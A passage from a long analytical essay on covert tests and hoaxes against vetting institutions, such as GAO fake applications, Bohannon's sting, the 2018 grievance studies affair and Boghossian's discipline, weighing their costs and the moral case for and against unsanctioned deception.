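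Tests for 2014 to 2016 had produced similar results, so ten years of warnings seem to have achieved little. The GAO stresses that nobody can generalise from these cases to everyone in the marketplace. The cases suggest that most well-made fake applications would get through, but they do not show how many of the 19.5 million people with subsidised cover in 2024 were fake. In July 2026 the GAO made two recommendations, and the department agreed to both (GAO 2026). One concerned insurance agents who act without the customer's consent, and the GAO suggested a one-time passcode to stop them.

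Appleby (2026), in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some*, reports that during 2026 the government also cancelled about 760,000 people's marketplace plans in a drive against fraud, then reinstated some of them. There is no evidence that the GAO's tests prompted the cancellations, but the reinstatements point to a limit of those tests, which used only fake applicants. As with Rosenhan's impostors, the results can't show how many honest people a stricter check would turn away.

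### Permitted tests compared with hoaxes

The GAO's tests are as realistic as any hoax, because the officials and companies had no warning. Tests run with editors' agreement are less realistic, mainly because a planted paper reaches the referees by a route that no genuine submission takes, rather than because of what the referees know. Schroter and colleagues admit that the *BMJ* would not usually send its referees such poor papers, presumably because its editors reject them first. The editors also made no real decision based on the referees' reports. These experiments therefore show what referees notice, but not whether the journal would have printed the papers. By contrast, Bohannon's flawed cancer paper tested the whole process from submission to acceptance.

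Hoaxers can also test a wider range of institutions, since they can approach anyone. Bohannon tested 304 journals, whereas Godlee and Schroter tested one and Emerson tested two, all of them reputable and interested in their own mistakes. *The present and future of peer review* notes that consent is hard to get for trials of peer review and that those who agree may not be typical. Such tests are also rare. Of 22 randomised trials covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, only two used invented papers with added errors. The GAO does not need consent, but it can run tests only where Congress has some authority, and it often picks easy or tempting targets. It chose ethics boards that required little paperwork, which would tend to raise the approval rate.

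Testers who have permission get much better access to records. Even a good hoax usually yields only a decision and perhaps a few referees' comments, and Bohannon could seldom tell why a journal had rejected his paper. The GAO interviewed both of the boards that had not approved its device and learned that they had worried about its safety, which was the right reason. In its insurance work, it also obtained enrolment and payment data for the whole federal marketplace, which showed that nearly 68,000 Social Security numbers had each been used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised cover in 2024. The GAO does not treat every case as fraud, but these data are far better evidence of the scale of the problem than twenty fake applicants.

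Testers who have permission are also easier to hold to account. An ethics committee approved Schroter's experiment, and outsiders decided whether to publish it because *BMJ* staff had run it. The GAO follows written standards for investigations and names the staff responsible. At the U.S. Senate hearing on the radioactive licence, both the GAO and the regulator had witnesses, so the regulator could answer in public. Nobody had a comparable right to question Rosenhan about his hospitals.

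One problem with accountability to Congress is that politicians choose the targets. Three Republican committee chairmen requested the latest insurance tests, and the GAO published the first results in December 2025, four weeks before a temporary increase in the subsidies was due to end. This doesn't make the results less true, but a legislator who likes a programme may never ask for a test of it.

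Secrecy can also weaken accountability even when everyone in charge has agreed to the test. According to MedPath, researchers running a later trial with a sham paper at one of Emerson's two journals decided not to enter their plan in a public register, presumably because they feared a referee would find it. They could have left a sealed, dated copy with someone independent, as a careful hoaxer would.

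### What permission cannot reach

An institution that knows its checks are poor has little reason to agree to a test. Probably few of the publishers on Beall's list would have agreed to Bohannon's experiment beforehand. If researchers had tested only willing journals, they would have concluded that peer review was more rigorous than it is.

Asking permission also fails when an institution's leaders are the problem. Only the *Social Text* editors could have approved Sokal's test from the inside, and they were the people he wanted to test. A publisher can sometimes authorise a test of its own editors without telling them. But a journal run by its editors has nobody above them to ask, and a publisher that profits from accepting bad papers will not want such a test.

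A public authority can override a refusal, as Congress did with Coast, but most journals and festivals have no such authority over them. Few people would want one, since a government that sent fakes to political magazines could easily use the results to punish its critics. The authority may also be part of the problem. Health officials saw no point in more checking, and the GAO could publish their answer but not make them change it.

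Covert tests could close part of this gap without deceiving anyone who had not agreed to them. A directory that vouches for journals could list only those that consent to an occasional fake submission, and a festival or certifier could accept similar terms from its sponsors. A journal that refused would lose its listing, and readers would learn something from the refusal. This would not have caught *Social Text* in 1996 unless its editors had cared about being listed, and it would not affect institutions that don't need anyone's endorsement.

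## What the hoaxes cost and how institutions responded

Testing an institution without permission burdens people who never agreed to take part. Critics of hoaxes describe many such burdens. Letters and journal notices document some, others are estimates, and several are supported only by the word of someone with a stake in the dispute. The 2018 grievance studies hoax is the best documented, because both sides published at length.

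### Referees, editors and the published record

The most common complaint is that hoaxers waste the time of unpaid referees. In Areo's *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), the hoaxers counted more than 40 substantial reports from editors and referees. Nobody recorded how long these took, but three to eight hours each seems a fair range for reading a paper closely and writing several hundred words about it. At that rate, 40 reports would have taken 120 to 320 hours. Editors also had to handle the submissions. If each of the 48 that Lindsay later mentioned took an hour or two, that adds 48 to 96 hours. The total would be roughly 170 to 420 hours, or between four and ten full-time working weeks.

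Spread over dozens of people, that is perhaps an evening or a day each. Some spent more time. Reilly says Yoder, the editor of *Sex Roles*, sent the paper about Hooters to three experts and put it through three rounds of revision. Referees reject many hopeless papers anyway, but they do it partly to help the author. Schieber, a first-time referee, recalled working out how to reject a hoax paper respectfully.

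The hoaxers also published referees' confidential comments, including some on papers that journals had rejected. The referees stayed anonymous, but editors could be identified from the names of their journals. In their report, the hoaxers named the editor of *Porn Studies* and wrote that she seemed not to understand the statistics in their paper, although a referee had sensibly told them to cut those statistics.

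The damage to the scholarly record seems to have been small. Reilly writes that journals published and later retracted all seven accepted papers. But only four had appeared when the hoaxers confessed, and according to Reilly's own notes, three journals printed retraction statements. Three others never mentioned the hoax in their pages, perhaps in some cases because they had nothing to retract. The editor of the seventh journal wrote a letter to *The Chronicle of Higher Education*.

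*Gender, Place and Culture* was slow to retract the dog park paper. In late July 2018, a Twitter account that mocks bad scholarship drew attention to the paper, and reporters began looking for its author. The journal asked her to prove her identity, then published an expression of concern. The paper was still online when the hoaxers confessed about two months later. The journal then retracted it because it could not confirm who the author was, according to PSU Vanguard's *Research misconduct findings for hoax articles prompt disciplinary review*.

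Nobody seems to have traced whether scholars cited any of the four papers as genuine in the meantime. There is better evidence that false descriptions of the papers spread. *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* identifies a peer-reviewed article and a Wikipedia entry that repeated the false claim that the dog park paper called for training men like dogs. That error came from the hoaxers' announcement, so retracting the paper did not correct it. The hoaxers avoided a more serious kind of harm by declining all four invitations from journals to referee other people's papers.

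### Scholars in the targeted fields

Many scholars in gender studies and neighbouring fields saw the hoax as a political attack. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda, then at the London School of Economics, argued that it was part of a longer campaign against their subject. They noted that the fake papers repeatedly featured sexual violence while the #MeToo movement was under way, and wrote that the invented descriptions of men objectifying women were unpleasant to read. There is no reason to doubt this account of how the hoax felt to its targets.

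The hoaxers ended their report by asking universities to review gender studies, critical race theory and other subjects. In Times Higher Education's *What the ‘grievance studies’ hoax is really about*, Alison Phipps, a scholar in one of these fields, called the request "chilling" and said it would feed right-wing attacks like those in Hungary. According to Reilly, one academic supporter of the hoax argued in the magazine *Quillette* that "trendy disciplines" with names ending in "studies" should lose their public funding.

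People on the right are documented using the hoax as an argument, but it is harder to establish whether any department lost money or students because of it. Phipps was making a prediction within days of the announcement, and the attacks in Hungary had already happened. A politician who wants to close a gender studies department can cite the hoax but doesn't need it. The hoax probably gave such politicians a useful anecdote, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision.

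### Proceedings against the hoaxers

Boghossian was the only one of the three authors with a university post, so only he faced a disciplinary process. Portland State treats personnel matters as confidential, and most of what outsiders know comes from letters he and his co-authors made public. The university considered whether he had fabricated data and, separately, whether he should have asked the ethics board before experimenting on editors and referees.

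| Date | Who acted | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2018 | Mark McLellan, vice president for research | Opened an inquiry into fabricated data and referred the project to the ethics board |
| 27 November 2018 | Committee of inquiry | Agreed unanimously that the dog park paper contained fabricated data, and called for further investigation |
| 14 December 2018 | Ethics board | Ruled that the project was research on human subjects and had needed its approval |
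| 21 December 2018 | McLellan | Barred Boghossian from research on people until he had completed training |
| 17 July 2019 | McLellan | Extended the ban to research with outside sponsors, because he had not done the training |

Pluckrose and Lindsay quote the 2018 letters at length in Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice*. The board reasoned that the hoaxers had gathered data about living people, the editors and referees, by communicating with them.

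Accounts of the outcome conflict. *Longtime PSU instructor quits, citing harassment, lack of free speech* (Powell, 2021) reported that the university had found Boghossian guilty of "research misconduct" for not seeking approval. But McLellan, in a statement quoted by PSU Vanguard, defined research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, which does not cover failing to seek approval. TheBlaze's *Prof who exposed 'biased academic left with fake studies' barred from research* (2019) and The Daily Wire both report that the final letter cleared him of all three and upheld only the violation concerning human subjects. Both outlets sympathised with him, but he had posted the letter online, where anyone could check it. The university has not explained why it dropped a charge that its committee had called unambiguous, though the committee had been deciding only whether to investigate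 further.

In their defence of Boghossian, Pluckrose and Lindsay argued that rules against fabrication exist to stop researchers who invent data to advance their careers and never mean to confess. That is a reasonable account of the rules' purpose and may be why the charge failed. They also argued that nobody can audit journals after warning them, so asking for approval would have made the project impossible. This argument is much weaker, because an ethics board can approve a deception without telling the people deceived, as happened when Sorokowski's team invented the unqualified editor Anna Szust. Boghossian didn't ask for approval, though he might have feared that a board at his own university would refuse or that word would get out.

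Boghossian asked his followers for letters of support. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Jordan Peterson and the biologist Richard Dawkins all sent letters, according to the magazine Reason. Pinker thought the university was using a principle of research ethics as a weapon against an unpopular opinion. Sokal wrote that there should be no disciplinary action. When Campus Reform, a conservative news site, requested McLellan's emails, it received more than 1,000 pages, nearly all of them letters supporting Boghossian. Because he had asked for the letters, their number is weak evidence of what academics in general thought.

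Others disagreed about how serious the offence was. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, denied that it was misconduct in *An exposé of lax publishing standards is not research misconduct* (Flier 2019). In University Affairs' *Even an academic hoax needs ethics approval*, a bioethics student replied to such defences that the hoaxers would have made a stronger point if they had gone through an ethics board. The classicist Joel Christensen thought that Boghossian had committed academic fraud by design and might deserve some sanction, but not dismissal.

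The formal penalty was fairly light. In a July letter quoted in The Federalist's *Portland State U Punishes Professor For Proving Gender Studies Is A Joke* (2019), McLellan complained of "questionable ethical behavior", and he reported his concerns to Boghossian's superiors. According to The College Fix's *Portland State bans professor from research for getting ‘grievance studies’ hoaxes published*, he also warned that Boghossian could lose his job if he did further research. But the research ban would end when Boghossian finished a training course and met an administrator, and he kept teaching until he resigned in September 2021.

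The informal consequences may have been worse. Boghossian's *My University Sacrificed Ideas for Ideology. So Today I Quit* (2021) describes swastikas in the toilets with his name under them, bags of faeces at his office door, and strangers who spat on him. These are his allegations, and the university would not comment on his departure. He dates the swastikas to 2017, soon after "The Conceptual Penis". Some of his disputes with the university began even earlier, so the 2018 hoax cannot explain all of them. His co-authors had no employer to discipline them, and Reilly notes that the project brought all three a large audience through podcasts and YouTube.

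William Epstein's case went to his professional association instead of his employer. According to NCCPR, a group of journal editors complained to the National Association of Social Workers that he had deceived them without their informed consent. He could have lost his membership, but the case ended in his favour. John Schuerman, editor of *Social Service Review*, led the complaint. His journal had not been fooled, because an editor noticed that part of the fake paper came from an earlier article. Some observers thought the editors were acting out of wounded pride, but that does not explain Schuerman's role well, since his journal had caught the fake. He may simply have objected to the deception.

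### People outside the vetting institutions

Late in 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites were carrying out European and Californian privacy laws. Their software emailed website operators under invented names, asked how they would handle a request for personal data, and cited the legal deadline for a reply. Unlike referees, who volunteer to judge strangers' work, these operators had not volunteered.

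This was a covert test of compliance, not strictly a hoax on a vetting institution, but it shows how widely a deception can cause harm. Some recipients ran personal blogs or small sites with no legal department. They thought the emails were the first step towards a lawsuit, and several said they had lost sleep or sought legal advice. Nobody has added up what they spent, so the evidence for these harms is the recipients' own accounts.

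Complaints grew quickly once people traced the emails to Princeton. In December the lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologised publicly, took responsibility, stopped the emails and promised to delete the replies. The study therefore burdened the recipients without producing any findings about privacy.

Princeton's ethics board had reviewed the plan beforehand and decided that it was not human subjects research because the questions concerned websites' practices, not the people answering. Portland State's board reached the opposite conclusion about editors, although in both cases researchers sent deceptive messages to individuals to learn how their organisations behaved. Consulting a board therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider the people who open the emails. A trial run with twenty small websites, followed by a phone call to each, would probably have revealed this problem.

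### Tightened checks and boundary work

Some institutions changed after a test. In November 2013, a month after Bohannon's article, the Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association expelled two publishers whose journals had accepted his fake paper and put a third, Sage, under review. The American agencies that the GAO deceived also tightened several procedures. In these cases, someone with authority over the institution could insist on a change.

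Most of the journals in the 2018 hoax had nobody like that above them and said little. The television journalist John Stossel tried to interview the editors, and according to TheBlaze only Roberto Refinetti of *Sexuality and Culture* agreed. He blamed the hoaxers, telling Stossel they had deceived people "without much of a reason".

Other academics responded at length, and Reilly interprets their responses as boundary work. This is the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for how members of a profession protect their authority by arguing about what counts as proper work. Reilly studied 35 pieces that academics published in the six months from October 2018. The editors among these academics mostly treated the hoaxers as outsiders who had broken the rules. One called them "conspirators" and another compared them to "outside agitators". The editors then reaffirmed that peer review was fallible but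 sound.

The hoaxers' supporters said ideology had corrupted scholarship by replacing reason, while critics said the hoaxers had corrupted it with false data and false names. Defenders of peer review also contradicted one another. The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote that papers this bad would never get through in sociology, economics or chemistry, but others, including Yoder, replied that any field is vulnerable to an author who invents data. Nobody could settle the matter without a comparison group, and few of the participants seem to have suggested trying to settle it.

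An editor doing boundary work may be telling the truth when she says that the referees followed the journal's procedures. Yoder offered to publish the details of how her journal had handled its hoax paper. Her offer was much more useful than calling the hoaxers names, because the details would have let outsiders judge the procedure for themselves.

The academics in Reilly's sample also proposed reforms. Some wanted open peer review, in which the reports are public, or checks on research materials after acceptance. The editor Sandra Thomas suggested that referees should decline papers they have strong feelings about, and that editors should train referees better. Reilly does not follow up on whether any journal adopted these proposals.

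The hoaxers had predicted that journals would respond by demanding proof of identity, and called this a poor solution because it would protect journals from embarrassment without improving their judgement. They were largely right, since a demand for identification helped expose the dog park paper but would have caught a sensible paper under a false name just as easily.

Lagerspetz concludes in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020) that the project's end shows that the scientific community uncovers fraud in the long run. That seems too generous, because the first doubts came from a Twitter account and reporters, after referees and an editor had praised the paper. The paper was also the most ridiculous of the four in print, and a fraudster would have chosen a duller subject that drew less attention.

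### Public trust and later vetting

Critics often say that hoaxes damage public trust. Reilly cites Grech, who warns in *Early Human Development* that hoaxes, like fraud, harm science and reduce trust in institutions. Staller, an editor of a social work journal, worried more about trust among colleagues. If referees start by suspecting every author of fraud, she argued, universities will become "more dangerous and less civil places".

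Both fears are plausible, but no study seems to have measured whether hoaxes reduce public trust or make later vetting better or worse. The hoaxers' first video had more than 945,000 views on YouTube when Reilly was writing, which shows that people were interested, but many viewers may have already distrusted gender studies.

Measuring the effect on trust would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show a random half of a survey sample a news report about a hoax, ask everyone how much they trust academic journals, and ask again some months later. Even a clear fall in trust would not settle whether the hoax had done harm. It would be an improvement if people thought less of a careless journal they had trusted too much, but harmful if they also lost confidence in careful journals that nobody had tested, so researchers should ask about those separately.

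The effect on vetting is harder to measure, because journals seldom publish what they catch. Neither the GAO's repeat test of nuclear licensing nor Rosenhan's warning to the teaching hospital produced a usable comparison. The closest model is Carlisle's before-and-after count of false data at *Anaesthesia*, although worry about fraud, not a hoax, prompted the new checks there. A journal fooled by a hoax could keep the same kind of count, if it also recorded how many honest authors its new checks delayed or turned away.

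## The moral arguments for and against unsanctioned hoaxes

The documented harms of hoaxes are mostly modest, so if only harm mattered, a fairly good reason would be enough to justify one. But a hoaxer also lies to people who did nothing to invite it, and most of us think a lie needs justification even when it does little damage.

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok describes what such a justification would require. She starts from a presumption against lying, partly because liars tend to think too well of their own motives and underestimate the damage. She says a would-be liar should first look for a truthful way to reach the same end, then weigh the moral reasons for and against the lie, and finally ask whether reasonable people would accept it if they knew about it. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a summary of her method for counsellors, calls the final step the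 "Test of Publicity" and treats lying as a last resort.

The test seems to favour hoaxers, because they plan to tell the public anyway. But they have to convince the editors and referees who might be deceived next, as well as the readers who enjoy the joke.

### The case in six premises

A hoaxer could put the following case to those editors and referees:

1. People rely on the institution's checks and would be worse off if the checks failed.
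2. There is specific reason to suspect that the checks do fail.
3. No open or permitted method would show whether they fail.
4. The planned hoax would show it.
5. The harm will be small and reversible, and will fall mainly on the people responsible for the checks.
6. The hoaxer will disclose everything promptly and answer for the deception.

If all six are true, the hoaxer concludes, the hoax is permissible. Someone who thinks that lying is always wrong will reject this, but the codes that govern deceptive research set much the same conditions. Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce the American Psychological Association's standard, which lets psychologists deceive people only if the study has significant value and no effective method without deception is feasible. The association was still revising its ethics code in August 2026, according to its *Ethics Committee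 Presents*. Swedish law allows research without consent if the work is important and of high quality and there is no other way to get the information.

The nearest thing to an accepted precedent is correspondence testing, in which researchers answer a job advertisement with two invented applications that are equally good but differ in, say, the ethnic origin the names suggest, and count how often employers prefer one to the other. Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, argued that researchers may deceive employers in this way. Zschirnt (2016), in *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing*, sets out their four reasons: dishonesty is common in job and housing markets, discrimination does great harm, the test barely inconveniences employers, and no other method is as accurate or transparent. American courts have accepted similar evidence in housing cases,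 and one judgment called the deception "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination".

Not all four reasons apply to hoaxes on journals. Scholars usually expect honesty from one another, so a hoaxer cannot argue that everyone in the market lies. That argument is stronger for hoaxes on product certifiers, whose job includes dealing with manufacturers who cheat. Lazy editors, unlike employers who discriminate, usually aren't breaking the law. The claim of superior accuracy is true of correspondence tests because they pair every application with a matched one, which most hoaxes don't do.

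### Reliance and suspicion

People rely on some vetting institutions much more than on others. A patient with a breast implant depends on the certifier even if she has never heard of it. Few people depend on the *Journal of Badiou Studies*, which is devoted to the French philosopher Alain Badiou. According to al-Gharbi, the philosophers Philippe Huneman and Anouk Barberousse got a deliberately nonsensical article published there to dispel what they saw as a cult around Badiou. The editors blamed a lack of money and time. The philosopher Justin Smith thought the joke was therefore on the people who ran a badly resourced journal, and that scholarship would be better off without such a journal.

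Smith may well be right about the journal, but its obscurity made the hoax less worthwhile as well as easier. Bohannon had a better target in the Directory of Open Access Journals because it vouched for the journals it listed.

The hoaxer must have evidence for the suspicion beforehand. Bohannon had Beall's list of suspect publishers. According to al-Gharbi, the 2018 hoaxers argued that gender studies and its neighbours had great influence and that their commitment to activism gave a principled reason to doubt the fields' rigour. This reason is weak, since it would apply equally to public health or to economists paid by businesses. The hoaxers should also have become less suspicious of the journals when their obvious hoaxes were rejected early on.

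*Hoax on Hoaxes, First Attempt* uses a moral verdict on the field, instead of suspicion, to decide whether a hoax is justified. It argues that hoaxes are justified against "unethical fields" and unjustified against ethical ones. The paper was itself a hoax, which Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote under the borrowed name of a retired history professor. It first argues that theft is usually wrong but that stealing nerve gas from a Nazi factory would be right. It then gives the hypothetical example of a peer-reviewed journal called *Lynching*, run by the Ku Klux Klan, and claims that hoaxing it would be right. From this single example it concludes that researchers may hoax fields that promote oppression, and that "the inverse is also true", so nobody may hoax a field that fights oppression. By this standard, the paper rules out hoaxes against gender studies but permits them against physics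 and evolutionary psychology.

The inference is bad. An inspector may be right to visit a filthy restaurant without warning, but it doesn't follow that a surprise visit to a clean one is wrong.

The argument also begs the question. A hoax is a way of finding out whether a field's checks work, but under this rule a hoaxer can test only the fields he has already condemned, so he learns nothing that could change his mind about those or the ones he admires. Bad aims are also not the same as bad checking. A field with admirable aims may have careless referees, and the editors of *Lynching* might scrutinise every manuscript. Since no decent person relies on that journal, hoaxing it would be sabotage rather than a test, though it might still be justified.

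The hoaxers wrote the argument to parody people who approve of hoaxes only on their opponents. The *Journal of Gender Studies* rejected the paper, but the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* accepted a reworked version, which argued that humour and hoaxes may be used to promote social justice but not to mock it. Critics of gender studies make the same mistake in reverse if they say that the field deserves a hoax because it is corrupt, since that assumes what the hoax was meant to show.

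### Last resort and design

Siebert and Schreven (2019), in *Protean Uses of Trust*, interviewed 28 biomedical scientists and journal editors in the UK about hoaxes. One interviewee defended hoaxes by asking, "How else would you do it", since an editor who admitted that peer review worked badly would be devaluing his own journal. That is a good reason not to rely on asking editors, but critics have other open methods. Al-Gharbi describes the ordinary one, in which a critic picks prominent, much-cited works, shows that their errors point in the same direction, and publishes the criticism in one of the field's own journals.

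He thinks the 2018 hoaxers avoided this partly because they found the literature too vague to refute and its authors tended to dismiss outsiders as not understanding it. Both are real obstacles, but whether an open method is enough depends on the claim. A critic can support the claim that a field publishes bad work by reading that work and criticising it, but testing whether the field's referees would accept obvious nonsense may require sending them some.

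Michael Shermer, whose magazine *Skeptic* revealed the "Conceptual Penis" hoax, writes (2023, in *Deconstructing Hoaxes*) that it would not have mattered to him if the paper had appeared in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, because he wanted to expose bad scholarship, not fool editors. If that was the aim, an open parody would have done just as well without deceiving anyone.

A hoaxer should also ask for permission first, unless they have good reason to think that asking is useless. Al-Gharbi finds it plausible that an ethics board would have refused the 2018 project on political grounds. If the hoaxers had asked and a board had refused for bad reasons, the refusal letter would have been useful evidence for them.

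Even firm opponents of hoaxes allow some deception as a last resort. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib (2016) condemn Bohannon's test of 304 journals, but they approve of reporters from *Science* who posed as graduate students to investigate Chinese agencies that sell authorship of papers. They say this was perhaps the only way to expose the agencies. Bohannon's case seems similar, since a publisher that takes fees without refereeing papers is no more likely than an agency to admit it. Outsiders can read what such a journal publishes, but they can't tell from this whether a referee saw it. Bohannon's test also did some good, since the directory removed 114 journals, according to Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib.

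Shermer sees nothing unethical in a hoax if nobody gets hurt and the hoaxer reveals everything honestly. He compares hoaxers to magicians, who also deceive people and can teach them how easily the mind is tricked. But a magician's audience buys tickets to be fooled. Hoaxers owe people who did not agree to be deceived more than a reminder that humans are gullible, even if some will find it pedantic to demand a proper design from a satirist.

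A well-designed hoax should also avoid tempting people into failures they would not otherwise commit. Defenders of correspondence tests answer the charge of entrapment by pointing out that the tester only watches an employer make an ordinary hiring decision. Hoaxers sometimes do more than watch. The directory complained that Bohannon had been "persistently pushing journals into accepting" his papers, and the 2018 hoaxers kept revising theirs to suit the referees. A patient enough hoaxer could probably get something into almost any journal, so hoaxers should fix the number of attempts and revisions in advance.

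### Harm and accountability

Correspondence testers take care to limit the burden on employers. According to Zschirnt, they usually contact each company only once, with two or three applications, and quickly decline any interview. They publish totals and do not name employers. Even so, the law professor Rolf Nygren advised a Swedish research ethics committee to reject two such studies, arguing that they put employers' reputations and money at risk.

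By that standard most hoaxes look careless, because hoaxers name journals and sometimes quote confidential reports. Naming journals is defensible, since authors and readers want to know which ones to avoid. But a volunteer referee bears much less responsibility than a publisher who takes fees for reviews that never happen, so a hoax on the publisher satisfies the premise about harm much better than a hoax on a small journal run entirely by volunteers.

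Hoaxes can also harm people who have no part in vetting. In 2015 Bohannon worked with a television reporter on a study that appeared to show that chocolate helps people lose weight. He got a significant result by p-hacking, or trying different data or analyses until something looks significant. A journal published the paper, and Bohannon boasted that he had "fooled millions". Some of those millions were presumably dieters, who could only have learned to distrust their newspapers. In the earlier test, he gave his invented authors African names, and the directory asked why. According to Siebert and Schreven, he thought editors would be less suspicious if they found nothing online about such authors. This may harm real African researchers if it makes editors warier of them, although nobody seems to have checked.

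Hoaxers need to do more than confess to be accountable for a hoax. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib complain that Bohannon never apologised to the editors whose time he had taken. The 2018 hoaxers kept their donors' names secret. Pluckrose said the donors had a right to privacy and could not have influenced the journals' decisions. She is right about the decisions, but as al-Gharbi notes, donors can influence which fields hoaxers pick and how they present the results. Researchers routinely disclose their funding for this reason.

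Hoaxers should also tell the people they deceived before telling the newspapers. Many correspondence testers never debrief employers, arguing that it would not help minority applicants and might get individual staff into trouble. A hoaxer about to name a journal publicly can't use this excuse.

### Civil disobedience and undercover reporting

Hoaxers resemble civil disobedients in that they break rules for what they regard as a public good. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. He thought it justified against clear and serious injustice, after ordinary appeals had failed. He also thought protesters should accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general.

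Much of Rawls's account of civil disobedience fits a good hoax. The hoaxer acts on principle, appeals to standards the institution claims to share, and uses the method as a last resort. A hoaxer can accept the consequences without pleading guilty. Epstein defended himself successfully before his professional association, and a protester may do the same in court. But Rawls also says that civil disobedience takes place openly and with fair notice, and a hoax would fail if the hoaxer gave notice. Protesters at segregated lunch counters in the 1960s deceived nobody about who they were or what they wanted. The analogy therefore supports confessing and being willing to face a hearing, but it cannot justify the deception.

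Undercover reporting is a closer match, because it does involve lying. In its code, the American Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to avoid undercover methods unless open ones will not produce information vital to the public. One famous investigation closely resembled a hoax on a vetting institution. In 1977 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and a civic group bought a bar, named it the Mirage, and recorded city inspectors taking bribes to overlook building and health violations. The stories caused a sensation, but the Pulitzer Prize board passed over them after some members objected to the deception. Reporters have disagreed about the case ever since.

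The inspectors at the Mirage were public officials who took bribes, while most victims of academic hoaxes are volunteers who made a mistake. A newspaper reporter also has an editor who can stop the story and an employer whom people can sue. Bohannon had the backing of *Science*, but the 2018 hoaxers reported in a magazine that one of them edited. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib also object that a scientist who sent fake papers to a large publisher would probably be banned from publishing, whereas Bohannon won praise. They think journalists and scientists should follow the same standards. That seems right for how the fakes are handled, since a fake paper misleads readers just as much whoever wrote it. But different jobs can justify different methods, and exposing a corrupt publisher is an ordinary part of a journalist's job.

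### Objections that survive the premises

Even if a hoax satisfies all six premises, critics can still object that referees and editors are research subjects who never consented. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the American rules for federally supported research on people, exempts some harmless experiments from the full requirements. The exemption does not cover studies that deceive people who haven't agreed beforehand to be misled, or studies that the researcher has reason to think subjects will find embarrassing. A hoax is ineligible for both reasons. An ethics board can still waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver, so a lack of consent makes approval harder to get but does not rule it out.

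*How to Save Honesty in Human Subject Research* (2024), a post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), argues that debriefing does not repair the wrong of deceiving people, because nobody can consent to a deception that has already happened. On this view, someone who plans to apologise later cares more about the plan than about being honest. Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* accepts that deception is incompatible with informed consent, but argues that some people can still choose freely to take part through what he calls indirect consent. Referees who agreed to receive an occasional fake paper would be giving something like indirect consent, but their agreement would make the hoax a permitted test, so this argument cannot justify an unsanctioned one.

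If lack of consent were enough to make a hoax wrong, correspondence tests for racial discrimination would be wrong too, and few people believe that. Frank Bovenkerk defended these tests by arguing that employers cannot expect privacy in hiring, because it is not a purely private matter and the law forbids discrimination. An editor's decision to publish is at least as public as a hiring decision. Referees' reports are confidential, so lack of consent seems a much stronger objection to quoting them than to announcing that a journal accepted a fake.

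Another worry is that hoaxes reduce the good faith that vetting depends on. A 2008 study by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, described in the World Bank blog post *(Mis)Leading from Behind (the Scene)*, found that people who learned that a laboratory experiment had deceived them were less likely to return for another, and those who did return behaved differently. One of Siebert and Schreven's interviewees, a scientist and editor, said that after reviewing a fake they "might possibly never review for that journal again". The hoaxer gets the attention while the harm is spread across every journal that needs referees, so hoaxers have too little reason to hold back.

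The evidence is thin, since the laboratory experiments didn't test referees and one interviewee only predicted a resignation. Siebert and Schreven found that defenders of hoaxes also appealed to trust, because they expected exposure to lead to repairs. A hoax could both damage trust and prompt repairs that restore it. A hoaxer can protect trust in good journals by reporting refusals as prominently as acceptances, so that careful journals benefit from the test.

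Hoaxers also appoint themselves and usually pick targets they dislike. Critics of the 2018 hoax called this "punching down" at fields that were already marginal. The hoaxers replied that the fields were influential and that work on race and sex matters too much to be done badly. That is a fair defense of choosing this target, but if only opponents test fields, the public will hear about failures in the fields with the most energetic opponents and know little about the rest.

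A hoaxer's dislike of his target does not make his result false, and an outsider may notice what insiders overlook. But a hoaxer can show good faith by running the same test at the same time on journals he respects. Epstein and Mahoney both tested their own professions, which would have made it harder to accuse them of bias, although they still received complaints.

The most general objection is that if one person may submit a hoax, so may everyone. Al-Gharbi draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. He argues that if many writers who dislike a field flooded its journals with fakes, peer review and citation would become much less reliable. A referee who reviews ten papers a year would see a hoax once a century on average if one submission in a thousand were a hoax, but once every two years if one in twenty were. At the higher rate,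 she would probably begin each review by wondering whether the author was real. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib add that fraudsters could excuse real misconduct by calling it a sting.

Defenders can reply that their rule permits hoaxes only when all six premises are true, so there would be few hoaxes if everyone followed it correctly. This is a good reply to Kant's test, but people will not follow the rule correctly, because each hoaxer judges his own case and most are already convinced that the target deserves it. Rawls considered a similar problem and thought that groups equally entitled to break the law in protest may have to coordinate so that their combined protests do not undermine respect for law. Hoaxers could likewise submit their plans to a shared register that limited how often anyone tested a given journal. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would depend on hoaxers agreeing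 to wait their turn.

### Three pairs of cases

If a blogger had sent the GAO's fake surgical device to the same three ethics boards, the lie, the boards' wasted hours and the evidence would have been the same. But the GAO's staff follow written standards, and legislators can question them. Very few agencies have the power to run such tests, so allowing the GAO's does not mean allowing everyone's. The blogger would have to make up for the lack of these safeguards, for example by getting an ethics board's approval and filing the plan with an independent party.

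Testing need not be left to officials. American courts have accepted the evidence of testers in discrimination cases, and the Supreme Court has confirmed their standing to sue. These testers need not work for the government, but a law defines the wrong and a judge examines the evidence, safeguards that academic hoaxes usually lack. No official auditor should send fakes to political magazines, so only a private person could properly test a journal like *Social Text*. That gives the private person a better reason to act, but the other premises still apply.

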